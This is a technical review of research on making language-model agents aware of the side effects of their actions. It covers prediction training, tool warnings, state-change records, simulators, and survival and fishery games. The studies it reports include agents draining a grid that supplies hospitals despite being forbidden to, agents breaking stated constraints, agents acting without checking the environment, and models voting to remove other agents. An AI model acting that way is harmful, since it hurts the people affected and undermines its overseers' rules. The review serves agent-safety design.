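The method uses no reward and the same total number of training updates as imitation alone. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, 21,031 expert steps produced 189,279 examples for prediction. Many alternative actions teach little because the environment only returns a message that nothing happens. Others have lasting effects, such as clicking "Buy Now" in the shopping environment, which leads to a page thanking the customer for the purchase.

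A second version, self-reflection, has the model compare the results and write an explanation, $c_i^j$, of why the expert's action was better than the alternative. It then learns to produce the explanation and the expert's action together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SR}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions in eight environments with three small models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are success rates in percent, except for SearchQA, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer.

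| Environment | Task | Imitation | Prediction, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | Laboratory experiments | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | Planning trips | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 | Using software tools | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench | Retail customer service | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | Questions that need several searches | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
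| WebShop | Online shopping | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | Tasks on realistic websites | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both versions beat imitation in all 24 combinations of model and environment. That pattern is more convincing than any single result, since a gain can be as small as the one on WebArena-Lite, about six of 165 tasks. Prediction helped most where the environment behaved consistently, and self-reflection helped most where a plan had to satisfy many constraints.

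The gains also appeared on tasks unlike those in training, but their size varied a lot. On ALFWorld's out-of-domain tasks, prediction raised Llama-3.1-8B's success from 63.3% to 78.1%, a bigger gain than on familiar tasks. On BFCLv3, where the new tasks had missing tools, missing information or a lot of irrelevant data, success rose only from 6.7% to 7.6%. All of that gain came from the tasks with a missing tool, where success rose from 1.3% to 4.0%.

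To find out whether the recorded results mattered, Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the same actions without the results. They first used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another, here the expert's action over the alternative. This reached 53.1% success on WebShop, compared with 58.6% for prediction. But the preference runs collapsed within tens of training steps, and 53.1% was their best score before that, so a more stable version might have done better. They also had the model explain the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to. That lowered success on WebShop to 25.0%, well below plain imitation.

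Prediction kept most of its advantage over imitation after later reinforcement learning. With Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop, its lead was 11.3 points before reinforcement learning and 10.9 points after. On ALFWorld the lead shrank from 5.4 points to 3.9. The detailed results contain exceptions to Zhang and colleagues' statement that the gap never reverses. On Musique, one of the four question sets in SearchQA, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 47.7 after imitation and reinforcement learning, compared with 45.9 when it had started with prediction and 46.5 with self-reflection. Both of their methods still scored higher than imitation on average over the four sets.

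### Whether the predictions cause the improvement

Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Distillation*, reran the prediction method as a baseline for their own method. They trained some models to predict next states before applying group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and others with GRPO alone. In five of eight comparisons, the models trained on prediction first succeeded less often on a single attempt. The largest gap was on WebShop with Qwen-2.5-7B, which succeeded 61.6% of the time with prediction training and 67.5% with GRPO alone. Both ScienceWorld gaps were at most one percentage point, too small to mean much.

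This is weaker evidence against Early Experience than it may appear. Ge and colleagues had no official code to work from, and their version skipped the training on expert demonstrations between prediction and reinforcement learning. It also used about 10,000 prediction examples on ALFWorld, where Zhang and colleagues used almost 190,000 and found that trying more alternatives helped. Even the baseline results differ, with GRPO alone bringing Llama-3.1-8B to 0.8% on WebShop in one paper and 55.0% in the other. When Ge and colleagues reran self-reflection with expert demonstrations on ScienceWorld, it beat imitation by 3.5 points, close to the original gain of 3.9.

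Their own method uses consequences in a different way. When an attempt goes wrong, the model identifies the step where it made a mistake and writes itself a short lesson. The system restores the environment to that step, and the model tries again with the lesson in its input. Training then removes the lesson and teaches the model to take the revised action anyway, so the agent learns to act as if it had already seen the consequence.

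Models trained this way solved more tasks than every baseline in all eight comparisons when given 128 attempts at each task, but on a single attempt they often did no better. The method needs an environment that the system can rewind and feedback that arrives in time. Ge and colleagues warn that the lessons may be unreliable when feedback is delayed, as it is with Friday's crash.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested more directly whether the content of the predictions matters. They took a method from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) in which a model predicts the next observation and earns a reward based on how close its prediction is. In one version, they replaced the true next observation with a real observation from a different moment, and in another, they set the reward by a coin flip. The table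 shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B on ALFWorld, in percent, with and without a list of the available actions in the model's input.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success with action list | Success without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 0.02 |
| True next observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 9.0 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3 | 34.6 | 14.5 |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8 | 30.4 | 14.3 |

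With the list, training on wrong answers kept about nine tenths of the improvement, even though it made the model much worse at predicting. Without the list, the model trained on the truth did worst of the three. All the trained models compared alternative actions more often than the untrained one, and they spent 2% to 3% of the time repeating the same steps, instead of 25%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from practice at reasoning about actions, regardless of what the model learns about their results.

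Che and colleagues found the same pattern with a second way of training predictions, but they didn't test the loss that Zhang and colleagues use. Zhang and colleagues didn't try mismatched states, so we don't know how much of their gain depends on correct ones. There is some evidence that the content can matter. Che and colleagues cite a controlled study of Rubik's cubes in which training on the true state of the cube made that state easier to read from inside the model. The easier it was to read, the more the model gained from later reinforcement learning.

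### Choosing what to predict

Some of what follows an action is random or irrelevant, and an agent can waste effort trying to predict it. *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023) reports that the benefit of prediction disappeared as the environment became more random.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds next-observation prediction to ordinary reinforcement learning without changing the reward, and limits how much unpredictable text influences training. If the model gives the next piece of text a probability $p$, the usual prediction loss pushes on the model with a strength of $1-p$. A random product code with a probability of 0.01 therefore produces a push of 0.99, almost the maximum. Lu and colleagues use a loss whose push is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 for the same code. They also ignore text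 that the model already predicts confidently, and reduce the weight on prediction as the agent's reward rises, so that prediction doesn't crowd out the task.

This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebShop from 60.6% to 68.6%. The gains were smaller when the agent already performed well. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a stronger algorithm improved from 90.8% to 91.8% on ALFWorld.

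Other methods are more selective about what the agent learns to predict. *Model What Matters* (2026) uses the agent's later responses to decide which observations it should learn to predict. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) has the agent state what it understands and what it is unsure about, and builds the prediction targets from those statements. It reports better results than plain next-observation training, and argues that a good target helps the agent make decisions and may not be the one that gives the most accurate predictions.

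This selection can leave out side effects that the designer cares about. On WebArena, Zhang and colleagues had the model summarize each new page with the task in mind and then predict the summary. Such a summary may well omit side effects, since the task didn't require them. Selecting targets by the agent's later responses could have the same problem, because if the agent ignores a broken vase, its responses don't show that the vase matters. A designer who wants the agent to learn about side effects should explicitly include them in the target.

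Auxiliary tasks can also fail for more ordinary reasons. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), having the agent predict its own internal representation of the next step was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found that predicting reward helped less than predicting other agents' movements, because the learning algorithm already estimated future reward. *Work in Progress* (2020) found that results were sensitive to the weight on the auxiliary task but had no clear relationship to how far ahead the agent predicted. Designers will usually have to try several versions on their own task.

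### Where the goal comes from

Almost all of these experiments measure how often an agent completes its task, sometimes in unfamiliar settings. That is capability generalization. The goal itself comes from the expert's demonstrations in Early Experience and from the reward in the method of Lu and colleagues. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) makes the division explicit. One model predicts what each possible action would lead to, and another, trained on reward, estimates how much that outcome is worth. (A designer can also give the agent a simulator to consult as a tool, which changes what it observes.)

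Prediction alone can't determine which goal an agent learns. An agent could learn to predict every frame of CoinRun's training levels and still pursue the end of the level instead of the coin, because the coin was always at the end. The out-of-domain tests in ALFWorld and BFCLv3 don't show which goal an agent learned, since they weren't built to separate the intended goal from a likely substitute.

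Only the experiments with changeable weights are relevant to goals, and in those the designer supplies the goal. They show that an agent can follow a new goal stated in terms of things it has learned to predict, but not that it will work out the right goal from its training. That ability is still useful to a designer, who can read the weights and correct them without retraining the agent.

A disk-clearing agent built this way could predict free space and the number of failed programs, and put a negative weight on failures. Its forecasts would have to extend to Friday, and its training would have to include episodes in which failures counted against it. Without such episodes, it might respond to the new weight as badly as the Doom specialist did when asked to stay healthy. Like the overseer in MONA, it would also need to see which programs read each folder.

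## Reporting consequences in tool outputs for language-model agents

A designer can tell a language-model agent about the consequences of its actions through the text that its tools return. The information can be a warning attached to a tool, a forecast before an action, or a record of what the action changed. Records have produced the clearest gains so far, in an experiment where the agents' instructions already contained the relevant rules.

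### Warnings attached to a tool

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. A program called a server offers tools, such as one that deletes files. The user's application, called the host, runs the model and passes its requests to the server. Since March 2025, servers have been able to label each tool with four yes-or-no hints, which a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post explains.

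| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, and not only add things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside parties, such as websites | True |

Hosts mostly use these hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. In the post's example, which is very close to the disk-clearing agent, a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the agent calls a deletion tool, and the host shows the user a list of the files to be deleted.

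The model may never see the hint. The Model Context Protocol schema, which defines the message format, presents hints as information for the host's software and the tool's written description as something that can help the model understand the tool. A designer who wants the model to read a warning should therefore put it in the description or in the tool's reply.

A fixed warning adds little, because a deletion tool gives the same one whether it removes an empty folder or the billing files. The agent already knows that deleting removes things, and the warning doesn't help it tell which deletions are harmful. The user who sees the confirmation dialog has a similar problem, since a list of file names doesn't show which programs need those files.

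The post describes other limits of hints. A server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so hosts shouldn't rely on hints from servers they don't trust. Hints also can't stop an action, so the post recommends network controls or a sandbox (a closed-off environment for the agent) where a designer needs a guarantee. The danger of a tool also depends on what else the agent can do. Searching a user's email is much riskier if the agent also reads untrusted web pages and can send messages out.

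Few servers provide useful labels. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools on reachable servers from the official MCP registry in July 2026. About 66% had a value for `destructiveHint`, but most of these were also marked read-only, which makes the value meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a meaningful value, and 3.1% were marked destructive. A host that applied the cautious default to every unlabeled tool would probably interrupt the user for many harmless actions. Hosts differ in how strictly they follow this default, and developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as unwanted interruptions.

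A label also protects nobody unless someone acts on it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) identifies two points at which a person can stop a destructive call. The host can ask the person before it passes the call on, or the server can ask through the host if the host supports this. If it doesn't, the server has to decide alone whether to proceed, and the MCP specification gives no rule for that decision. The paper doesn't count a confirmation that the model can give itself, because the model may have misread the task.

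The companies and developers behind MCP are considering labels on tool replies and labels that a server computes when a tool is called. A label computed during the call could depend on the folder, which would make it much more useful to the disk-clearing agent than a general warning about deletion.

### A clearance level that changes out of sight

A tool's reply often confirms only that the action worked. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what agents miss as a result. They built a test environment on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage equipment, support requests and staff accounts. The environment has more than 4,000 business rules, which make immediate changes to the database, and 55 active workflows, which can set off longer chains of changes. The agent acts through MCP tools and doesn't see the rules or workflows.

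In their main example, an agent has to assign two pieces of equipment, D and E, to a user, X. One of the constraints is that nobody may receive equipment that needs a higher clearance level than they have. X's clearance is just high enough for both items, so the job looks safe. But two hidden workflows are running:

1. When someone's equipment changes, the first workflow checks whether they now have more than three items. If so, it lowers their clearance by one level.
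2. When someone's clearance changes, the second workflow takes away any equipment that needs a higher level.

The table follows the example with invented numbers. X starts with three items and clearance level 3, and D and E both need level 3.

| Event | Plain reply | What a record of changes adds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent assigns D, so X has four items | Success | D, assigned to: nobody → X |
| The first workflow lowers X's clearance | – | X, clearance: 3 → 2 |
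| The second workflow takes D away again | – | D, assigned to: X → nobody |
| The agent assigns E, which X may no longer have | Success | E, assigned to: nobody → X |

The two success messages alone don't show an agent that D is gone or that assigning E broke the constraint. If the agent sees the second line of the record, it can stop before it assigns E.

A state-change record lists what an action altered in a system. Gupta and colleagues call theirs table audits. Each entry gives the table, column, old value and new value, and the audits include changes made by hidden workflows. In the experiment, the scaffold gave the agent the audit in addition to the plain reply.

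### What the records changed

They tested four models on 50 tasks, made from ten templates with five variations each. Tasks took 13 actions on average. Experts wrote ten constraints for the benchmark, such as a ban on giving anyone more than three active incidents at a time, and each task description included the constraints that applied. The table shows how often each model finished the task, how often it finished without breaking a constraint, and the average cost.

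| Model | Finished: plain reply | Finished: with records | No broken constraint: plain reply | No broken constraint: with records | Cost per task: plain reply | Cost per task: with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% | $0.14 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% | $0.41 | $0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% | $1.79 | $3.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% | $3.08 | $5.00 |

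With 50 tasks, each task counts for two percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 improved by three tasks, which could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 2 tasks to 15, which is harder to attribute to chance. Across all four models, runs that finished the task without breaking a constraint rose from 10 to 37 out of 200.

However, the models still often broke constraints. They finished the task but broke a constraint in 49 runs with plain replies and 47 with records (the first pair of columns minus the second). With records, half of the finished runs by Sonnet and GPT-5.1 combined still broke a constraint, even though the agent could see the evidence. The figures don't show how often unfinished runs broke constraints, so we can't tell whether violations fell overall.

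The records at least doubled the cost for two of the models. But if the figures are costs per attempt, the cost per successful run without a violation fell. For Sonnet, it fell from about $45 to $12.

Both groups of agents read the same constraints, so the records gave them knowledge, not a new aim. Similarly, the gauge was useful to the machine with a wear penalty because wear already reduced its reward. Gupta and colleagues didn't test agents that saw the records without the constraints, so their results don't show whether a model would protect X's equipment without being told to.

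### Seeing a change and acting on it

A separate test removed the need to plan. The models read 50 recorded sequences of actions, each of which broke a constraint, and had to name the constraint and the action responsible. GPT-5.1 was right 4% of the time with plain replies and 42% with records. Three other models improved from 4–6% to 24–36%.

The models usually did well with records when a sequence broke one constraint, but had trouble when it broke several. The inputs in the harder cases were also about twice as long, averaging 109,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) compared with 53,000. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the length was part of the problem.

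In the full tasks, agents lost track of people and equipment that changed several times. Sometimes a workflow undid a step the agent had completed, and the agent carried on as if the step still held. Agents generally did not try to undo violations. They were told to report tasks that were impossible without breaking a constraint, but none of the models identified these tasks correctly.

The test itself may cause part of this difficulty. Gupta and colleagues told agents to follow the order of steps in the task description closely, because in a real company the steps might happen weeks apart. An agent that foresaw a problem often couldn't reorder the steps to avoid it, and the right response was to stop and explain.

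Companies can't always provide such records. Logging every change is expensive and slow, and reading the logs often requires extra permissions. Gupta and colleagues therefore also asked models to predict the records. Over sequences of one to five actions, they scored the overlap between predicted and real changes, from 0% for no match to 100% for a perfect one. The three models they tested averaged between 18% and 22%. They often missed secondary changes, such as the extra table that the system updates when someone creates an incident. (Training on next states, as in the previous section, is one way to improve such predictions.)

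Agents also fail to check information that is available to them. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 47 tasks in simulated office, shopping and finance software. A scoring program compared the software's final state with the correct one, and any unintended change made the run a failure. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded in 55% of the tasks. Three human volunteers succeeded in 94% with the same tools and documentation, so the necessary information was mostly available. One of the main problems was that overconfident agents acted without first checking the environment. If agents have to request a report of side effects, some will probably not request it.

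### Letting the agent try an action first

A record of an action's consequences comes after the action, which is too late to save a file that nobody can restore. A designer can instead give the agent a simulator, where it can try an action and see the result before doing anything real.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine GPT, Llama and Qwen models that can read both text and images. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way through a 3D scene, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The simulator they could use as a tool was an exact copy of the current environment, so its forecasts were always right.

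The experiment had three modes. In the first, the agent didn't know about the simulator and took every action in the real environment. In the second, it could choose at each step between the simulator and the real environment. In the third, its instructions required it to simulate each action first. The table compares the first two modes, averaged over the four kinds of task.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Runs that used it at least once |
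|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with an exact simulator available. The GPT-5 family was the exception, but its average gains of one and two points could be due to chance. GPT-5 did improve from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake task. The paper's summary reports a loss of up to 5%, but Llama 4 Maverick lost 8 points on average.

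According to the summary, some agents used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. That figure comes from a different set of tasks, in which the models answered questions about images and could use a video generator to show another view or a later moment. GPT-5 never used the generator on those tasks. On the tasks with the exact simulator, even the model that used it least did so in about 7% of runs.

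Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15% of the forecasts. Some agents kept replanning without progress or repeated the same actions. Others misread the result, or simulated only the action they already favored and took the outcome as confirmation. Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, though this may be because agents asked for more simulations when they were already stuck. Requiring a simulation before every action lowered average success on all four kinds of task, and lowered it more than making the simulator optional did.

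The step limit may also have contributed to the losses. In the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, simulated steps count towards the same limit as real ones, so an agent that simulates a lot can run out of steps before it finishes, even if it understands every forecast. Running simulations outside this limit might improve results.

The goal was clear in all of these tasks, and the forecasts were accurate and relevant to it, but extra information can still harm an agent that doesn't make the best use of it. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the GPT-5 results give some reason to expect that more capable models will use a simulator better. A designer should therefore test the model they plan to use instead of relying on these averages.

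For the disk-clearing agent, a simulator could be a copy of the server where the agent runs its deletion first. But if the copy showed only Monday evening, the agent would see plenty of free space and nothing wrong. The designer would have to advance the copy's clock and run the scheduled programs until the billing run failed.

### Long reports that the agent has to open

A full account of consequences can be long. In one example from *World of Workflows*, a single update produces 88 recorded changes in four tables, even after the researchers left out tables that deal only with the system's internal setup. Many scaffolds save long outputs to a file and give the model a short preview or a list of contents. The full report then becomes part of the agent's observation only if the agent opens the file.

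Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, measured how the presentation of a simulation's output affects agents' accuracy. Their agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions using PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. In one condition, the scaffold put the program's report directly into the model's input, cutting the middle out of very long reports. In another, it gave the model a table of contents from which it could open the sections it wanted.

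GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42% to 60% of their runs with the table of contents. In those runs, they had usually asked the program to write selected results to a second file, and they answered from that. The second file had the same values with more digits, which led to mistakes. In one question, the report gave the acidity as 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. The agent cut off the last digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

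GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 11.3 points and GPT-5.2's by 7.9, although GPT-5.2's drop was not statistically significant. To rule out differences in the simulations, Zhang and colleagues took GPT-5.2's runs up to the first successful simulation and continued each one both with the report in the input and with the table of contents. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no clear overall loss, even though GPT-5.4 also often skipped the report.

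They then tried three remedies. Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help. Telling them which file was authoritative and to answer only from it reduced skipping to below 2% and brought GPT-5.2 back to about its original accuracy. It also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 81.6%, about eight points higher than with either original layout. Putting a report directly into the input whenever it was under 100,000 characters worked about as well for GPT-5.2, and didn't require knowing which file to trust.

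The loss of accuracy depended on questions whose answers often differed only in the last digit, so a designer shouldn't expect the same loss elsewhere. The skipping is more relevant to side effects. A disk-clearing agent that checks the free space with its own command already has the answer it was asked for, so it may not open a report on what else changed. Here, the command's output and the report would contain different information.

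### Error messages that stay in the input

Tools also report consequences when an action fails. The MCP schema recommends putting the error in the tool's reply so that the model can see it and correct itself. The error message then usually stays in the model's input for the rest of the task.

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied how failed actions and their error messages, when left in the text, affect success at ALFWorld's household tasks. A small model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no errors and in 6.7% of runs where this material made up at least 40% of the text. The runs with many errors may simply have had harder tasks, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. They stopped runs partway through and continued copies of each one from the same state with the same number of actions left. They inserted failed actions with their error messages into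 some copies and the same number of neutral turns, of the same length, into others. The table shows the change in success, in percentage points, compared with continuing from the original text.

| Turns inserted | Errors, a quarter of the way through | Neutral, a quarter of the way through | Errors, halfway through | Neutral, halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
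| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

The errors lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. With three turns, about two thirds of the loss came from the extra text alone. Removing one real failure from the input raised success by 2 to 2.5 points, and removing two raised it by 13.6 to 20 points. Those last figures come from a different set of runs, and removal also shortens the text, so they overstate the effect of the errors themselves.

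The results suggest keeping an error message once and dropping the repeats, or replacing a string of failed attempts with a sentence on what went wrong. They don't show that a designer should hide failures, because the inserted actions had left the environment unchanged and the experiment didn't compare useful error messages with useless ones. An agent that never sees an error may repeat it.

### Rewarding valid actions instead

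Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent the errors through training. They compared three ways of calculating the training signal. The first used only success at the task. The second added to this reward the share of the agent's tool calls that were valid, meaning that the tool could carry them out. The third calculated a separate advantage for each and mixed the two:

$$\hat{A} = (1-\lambda)\,A^{\text{success}} + \lambda\,A^{\text{valid}}$$

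The difference between the second and third methods matters because computing an advantage involves dividing by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose four attempts all fail, and the shares of valid calls are 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. If the designer adds validity to the reward, only validity varies, so the attempt with only valid calls gets an advantage of +1.41, however small the weight on validity. With separate advantages and $\lambda = 0.5$, it gets +0.71, because $\lambda$ scales the validity advantage by the same factor in every group.

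The ALFWorld results show how much this choice can matter. The error share is the average fraction of the text taken up by failed actions and their messages.

| Training signal | Success, 4B model | Error share, 4B model | Success, 8B model | Error share, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.9% | 18.1% | 31.4% | 6.7% |
| Success only | 17.8% | 23.7% | 31.2% | 8.7% |
| Validity added to the reward | 20.9% | 36.1% | 33.6% | 8.0% |
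| Separate advantages | 24.3% | 10.1% | 41.2% | 2.8% |

The comparison covered six combinations of model and environment, including mathematics with a code interpreter and questions about charts. Adding validity to the reward increased the error share in three of them, compared with rewarding success only. For the 4B model, fewer runs contained an error than before, so errors must have taken up far more of the runs that had them. Using separate advantages reduced the error share in all six combinations and gave the highest success in each.

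A valid action can still have harmful side effects, though. The tool carried out Monday's deletion without error, so a reward for validity would have encouraged it. A designer could use the same method with a measure of harm instead of validity, but would still have to find one.

### Choosing what to return, and when

The designer should first choose which changes to report, using the rules the agent has to follow, because selecting by relevance to the task could leave out side effects. In the clearance example, the scaffold could put any change to a person's clearance at the top of the reply, followed by a count of the other changes in each table and the name of the file with the full list. The counts matter because a filter built around known rules will miss harm that nobody expected. An agent that meant to edit one record and sees changes in four tables at least has a reason to look further.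 Including the old values also makes changes easier to reverse.

When to report a consequence depends mainly on whether the agent can undo the action. If it can, reporting the consequence afterwards is usually enough, provided the agent sees the report before the next step that depends on it. For a permanent deletion, the agent needs the information before it acts. A report of Friday's crash can't reach the agent until its next cleanup, so the scaffold would have to store the report until then.

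Even short warnings can add a lot of text, because most scaffolds resend the whole history to the model at every step. In *ComplexMCP*, Li and colleagues found that the descriptions of more than 300 tools took up about 30,000 tokens. The scaffold sent them 12 times in a typical task, for a total of about 360,000 tokens. Adding a 20-token warning to each of 300 tools would add about 72,000 tokens to such a task, mostly about tools the agent never uses. Putting the same warning in the reply to a relevant call would add far fewer tokens. Providers charge less for repeated text, but it still takes time to process.

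Finally, the designer has to decide whether the agent must ask for the information. Agents often leave reports unopened and simulators unused, yet the models in Qian and colleagues' experiment did worse when forced to simulate every action. A reasonable compromise is for the scaffold to run the check itself, but only before actions that are hard to undo, and return a short result. When the disk-clearing agent tries to delete the billing files, the scaffold could hold the command and reply that the monthly billing program reads this folder and will next run on Friday. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, but it doesn't rely on the agent to decide when to look, and it adds no text to harmless deletions.

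If the deletion must never happen, a message isn't enough. The designer should remove the agent's permission to delete that folder, or have the host ask a person to approve the deletion in a way that the model can't answer for them.

A designer can test these choices by comparing the report with neutral text of the same length, as Wang and colleagues did, since extra text can change behavior whatever it contains. The designer can also log which files the agent opened before it acted. If the agent deleted the billing files without opening the report, the designer should first change how the scaffold delivers the report. If the report was in the agent's input and it deleted the files anyway, the layout is less likely to be the cause, and the designer may need to give the agent a clearer instruction or change its training.

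## Showing agents the harm they do, and when they exploit the indicator

The agents in *World of Workflows* had instructions that listed the rules, so the state-change records helped them follow rules they had already been given. A designer may also want an agent to avoid harm that its instructions don't mention, or harm that it would benefit from causing. Several experiments have tested whether language models avoid such harm when they can see it and nobody changes their rewards. In other experiments, showing agents a report of results made their behavior worse because they started trying to improve the reported number.

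### Power taken from hospitals

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) introduces a survival game called DECIDE-SIM. Four copies of one language model each start with some power, use one unit per turn and try to last 13 turns. They can draw from a shared battery or tap a city grid, which gives 10 units at a time. The researchers told the agents that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, that tapping it harms people directly, and that they must not do it.

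When power is scarce, each agent starts with 10 units and needs 12.5 to survive. The battery holds 10 units, so all four agents can survive without harming anyone if each draws 2.5. In the other two settings, the agents start with 15 or 30 units, so they need no extra power.

Every agent therefore knew about the harm from the start, but this knowledge affected the 11 models very differently. Under scarcity, the agents using Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid, although fewer than half of them survived. Those using Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped it on 36 of 52 possible turns per run. Even with ample power, they tapped it about 25 times, for no benefit.

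Mohammadi and Yavari then added messages to the observations of two of the worst offenders, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each tap raised an agent's "guilt" score by 10, and the score then fell by 1 per turn. For the roughly three turns that the score stayed high, the agent's input included a message that it felt strong guilt and had "an impulse to rectify my mistake". Another message reported satisfaction when agents shared power or met to talk. Under scarcity, the share of turns spent tapping the grid fell from 69% to 15% for Gemini (16% in the detailed results) and from 60% to 13% for Qwen.

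They also tried putting the same sentiments in the prompt beforehand and adding a memory of past violations to the messages. The table shows the average number of violations per run.

| Power | Model | No messages | Moral text in prompt | Messages | Messages and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Gemini | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Scarce | Qwen | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Moderate | Gemini | 34.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
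| Moderate | Qwen | 27.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Ample | Gemini | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Ample | Qwen | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

The messages had a large advantage over the prompt in only one case, Qwen under scarcity. There, some agents that had read the moral text planned to take the power first and make up for it later. With ample power, the prompt did better than the messages for both models, although Qwen's results varied so much over ten runs that its difference could be due to chance. One likely reason is that a prompt can prevent the first violation, while the guilt message appears only after it.

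The messages may mainly have stopped agents from taking power they no longer needed. With messages and memory, Qwen's agents under scarcity tapped the grid about once each, and one tap gives an agent enough power to last the whole game. That is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the agents would give up something they needed to spare people.

It also isn't clear that a report of harm caused the improvement. The agents already knew what tapping the grid did, and the message added no facts about the hospitals. It told them how they felt and urged them to repair the damage, so it worked more like a well-timed instruction. Mohammadi and Yavari didn't compare the message with a neutral report, such as a list of the homes that had lost power. They tested the messages on only two models, both now old. The guilt score also works only for violations defined in advance.

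### Forecasts for a shared lake

An earlier experiment gave agents a forecast instead of a feeling. In the GovSim simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If the lake holds $h$ tons and the agents take $x$ in total, the stock doesn't shrink as long as

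$$2(h - x) \ge h, \quad \text{so} \quad x \le \frac{h}{2}$$

With a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Most of the models emptied the lake within two months. Across this scenario and two similar ones about pasture and pollution, even the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in only 53% of runs.

Piatti and colleagues then added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, the resource would shrink next month. On average the resource lasted four months longer and the agents collected more in total. The idea, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains, is that the agents may fail to cooperate because they can't predict the long-term effects of their actions.

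This result is less relevant to harming others than it may seem, because overfishing also reduces an agent's own later catch. That effect already mattered to the agents, and the sentence gave them a fact they lacked and did a calculation for them. When the models had to choose a catch without discussion, they picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used the same lake to study harm to a particular agent. The agents write laws as short programs and vote on them after a test run shows what each law would do. When the lake can't feed everyone, some laws remove a member of the group. Rehm had eight models vote on slightly different versions of one such law. They cast 8% of votes in favor when the test run identified an agent that the law would remove at once, and 55% when the removal would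 come in a later round, so that the test run showed no victim.

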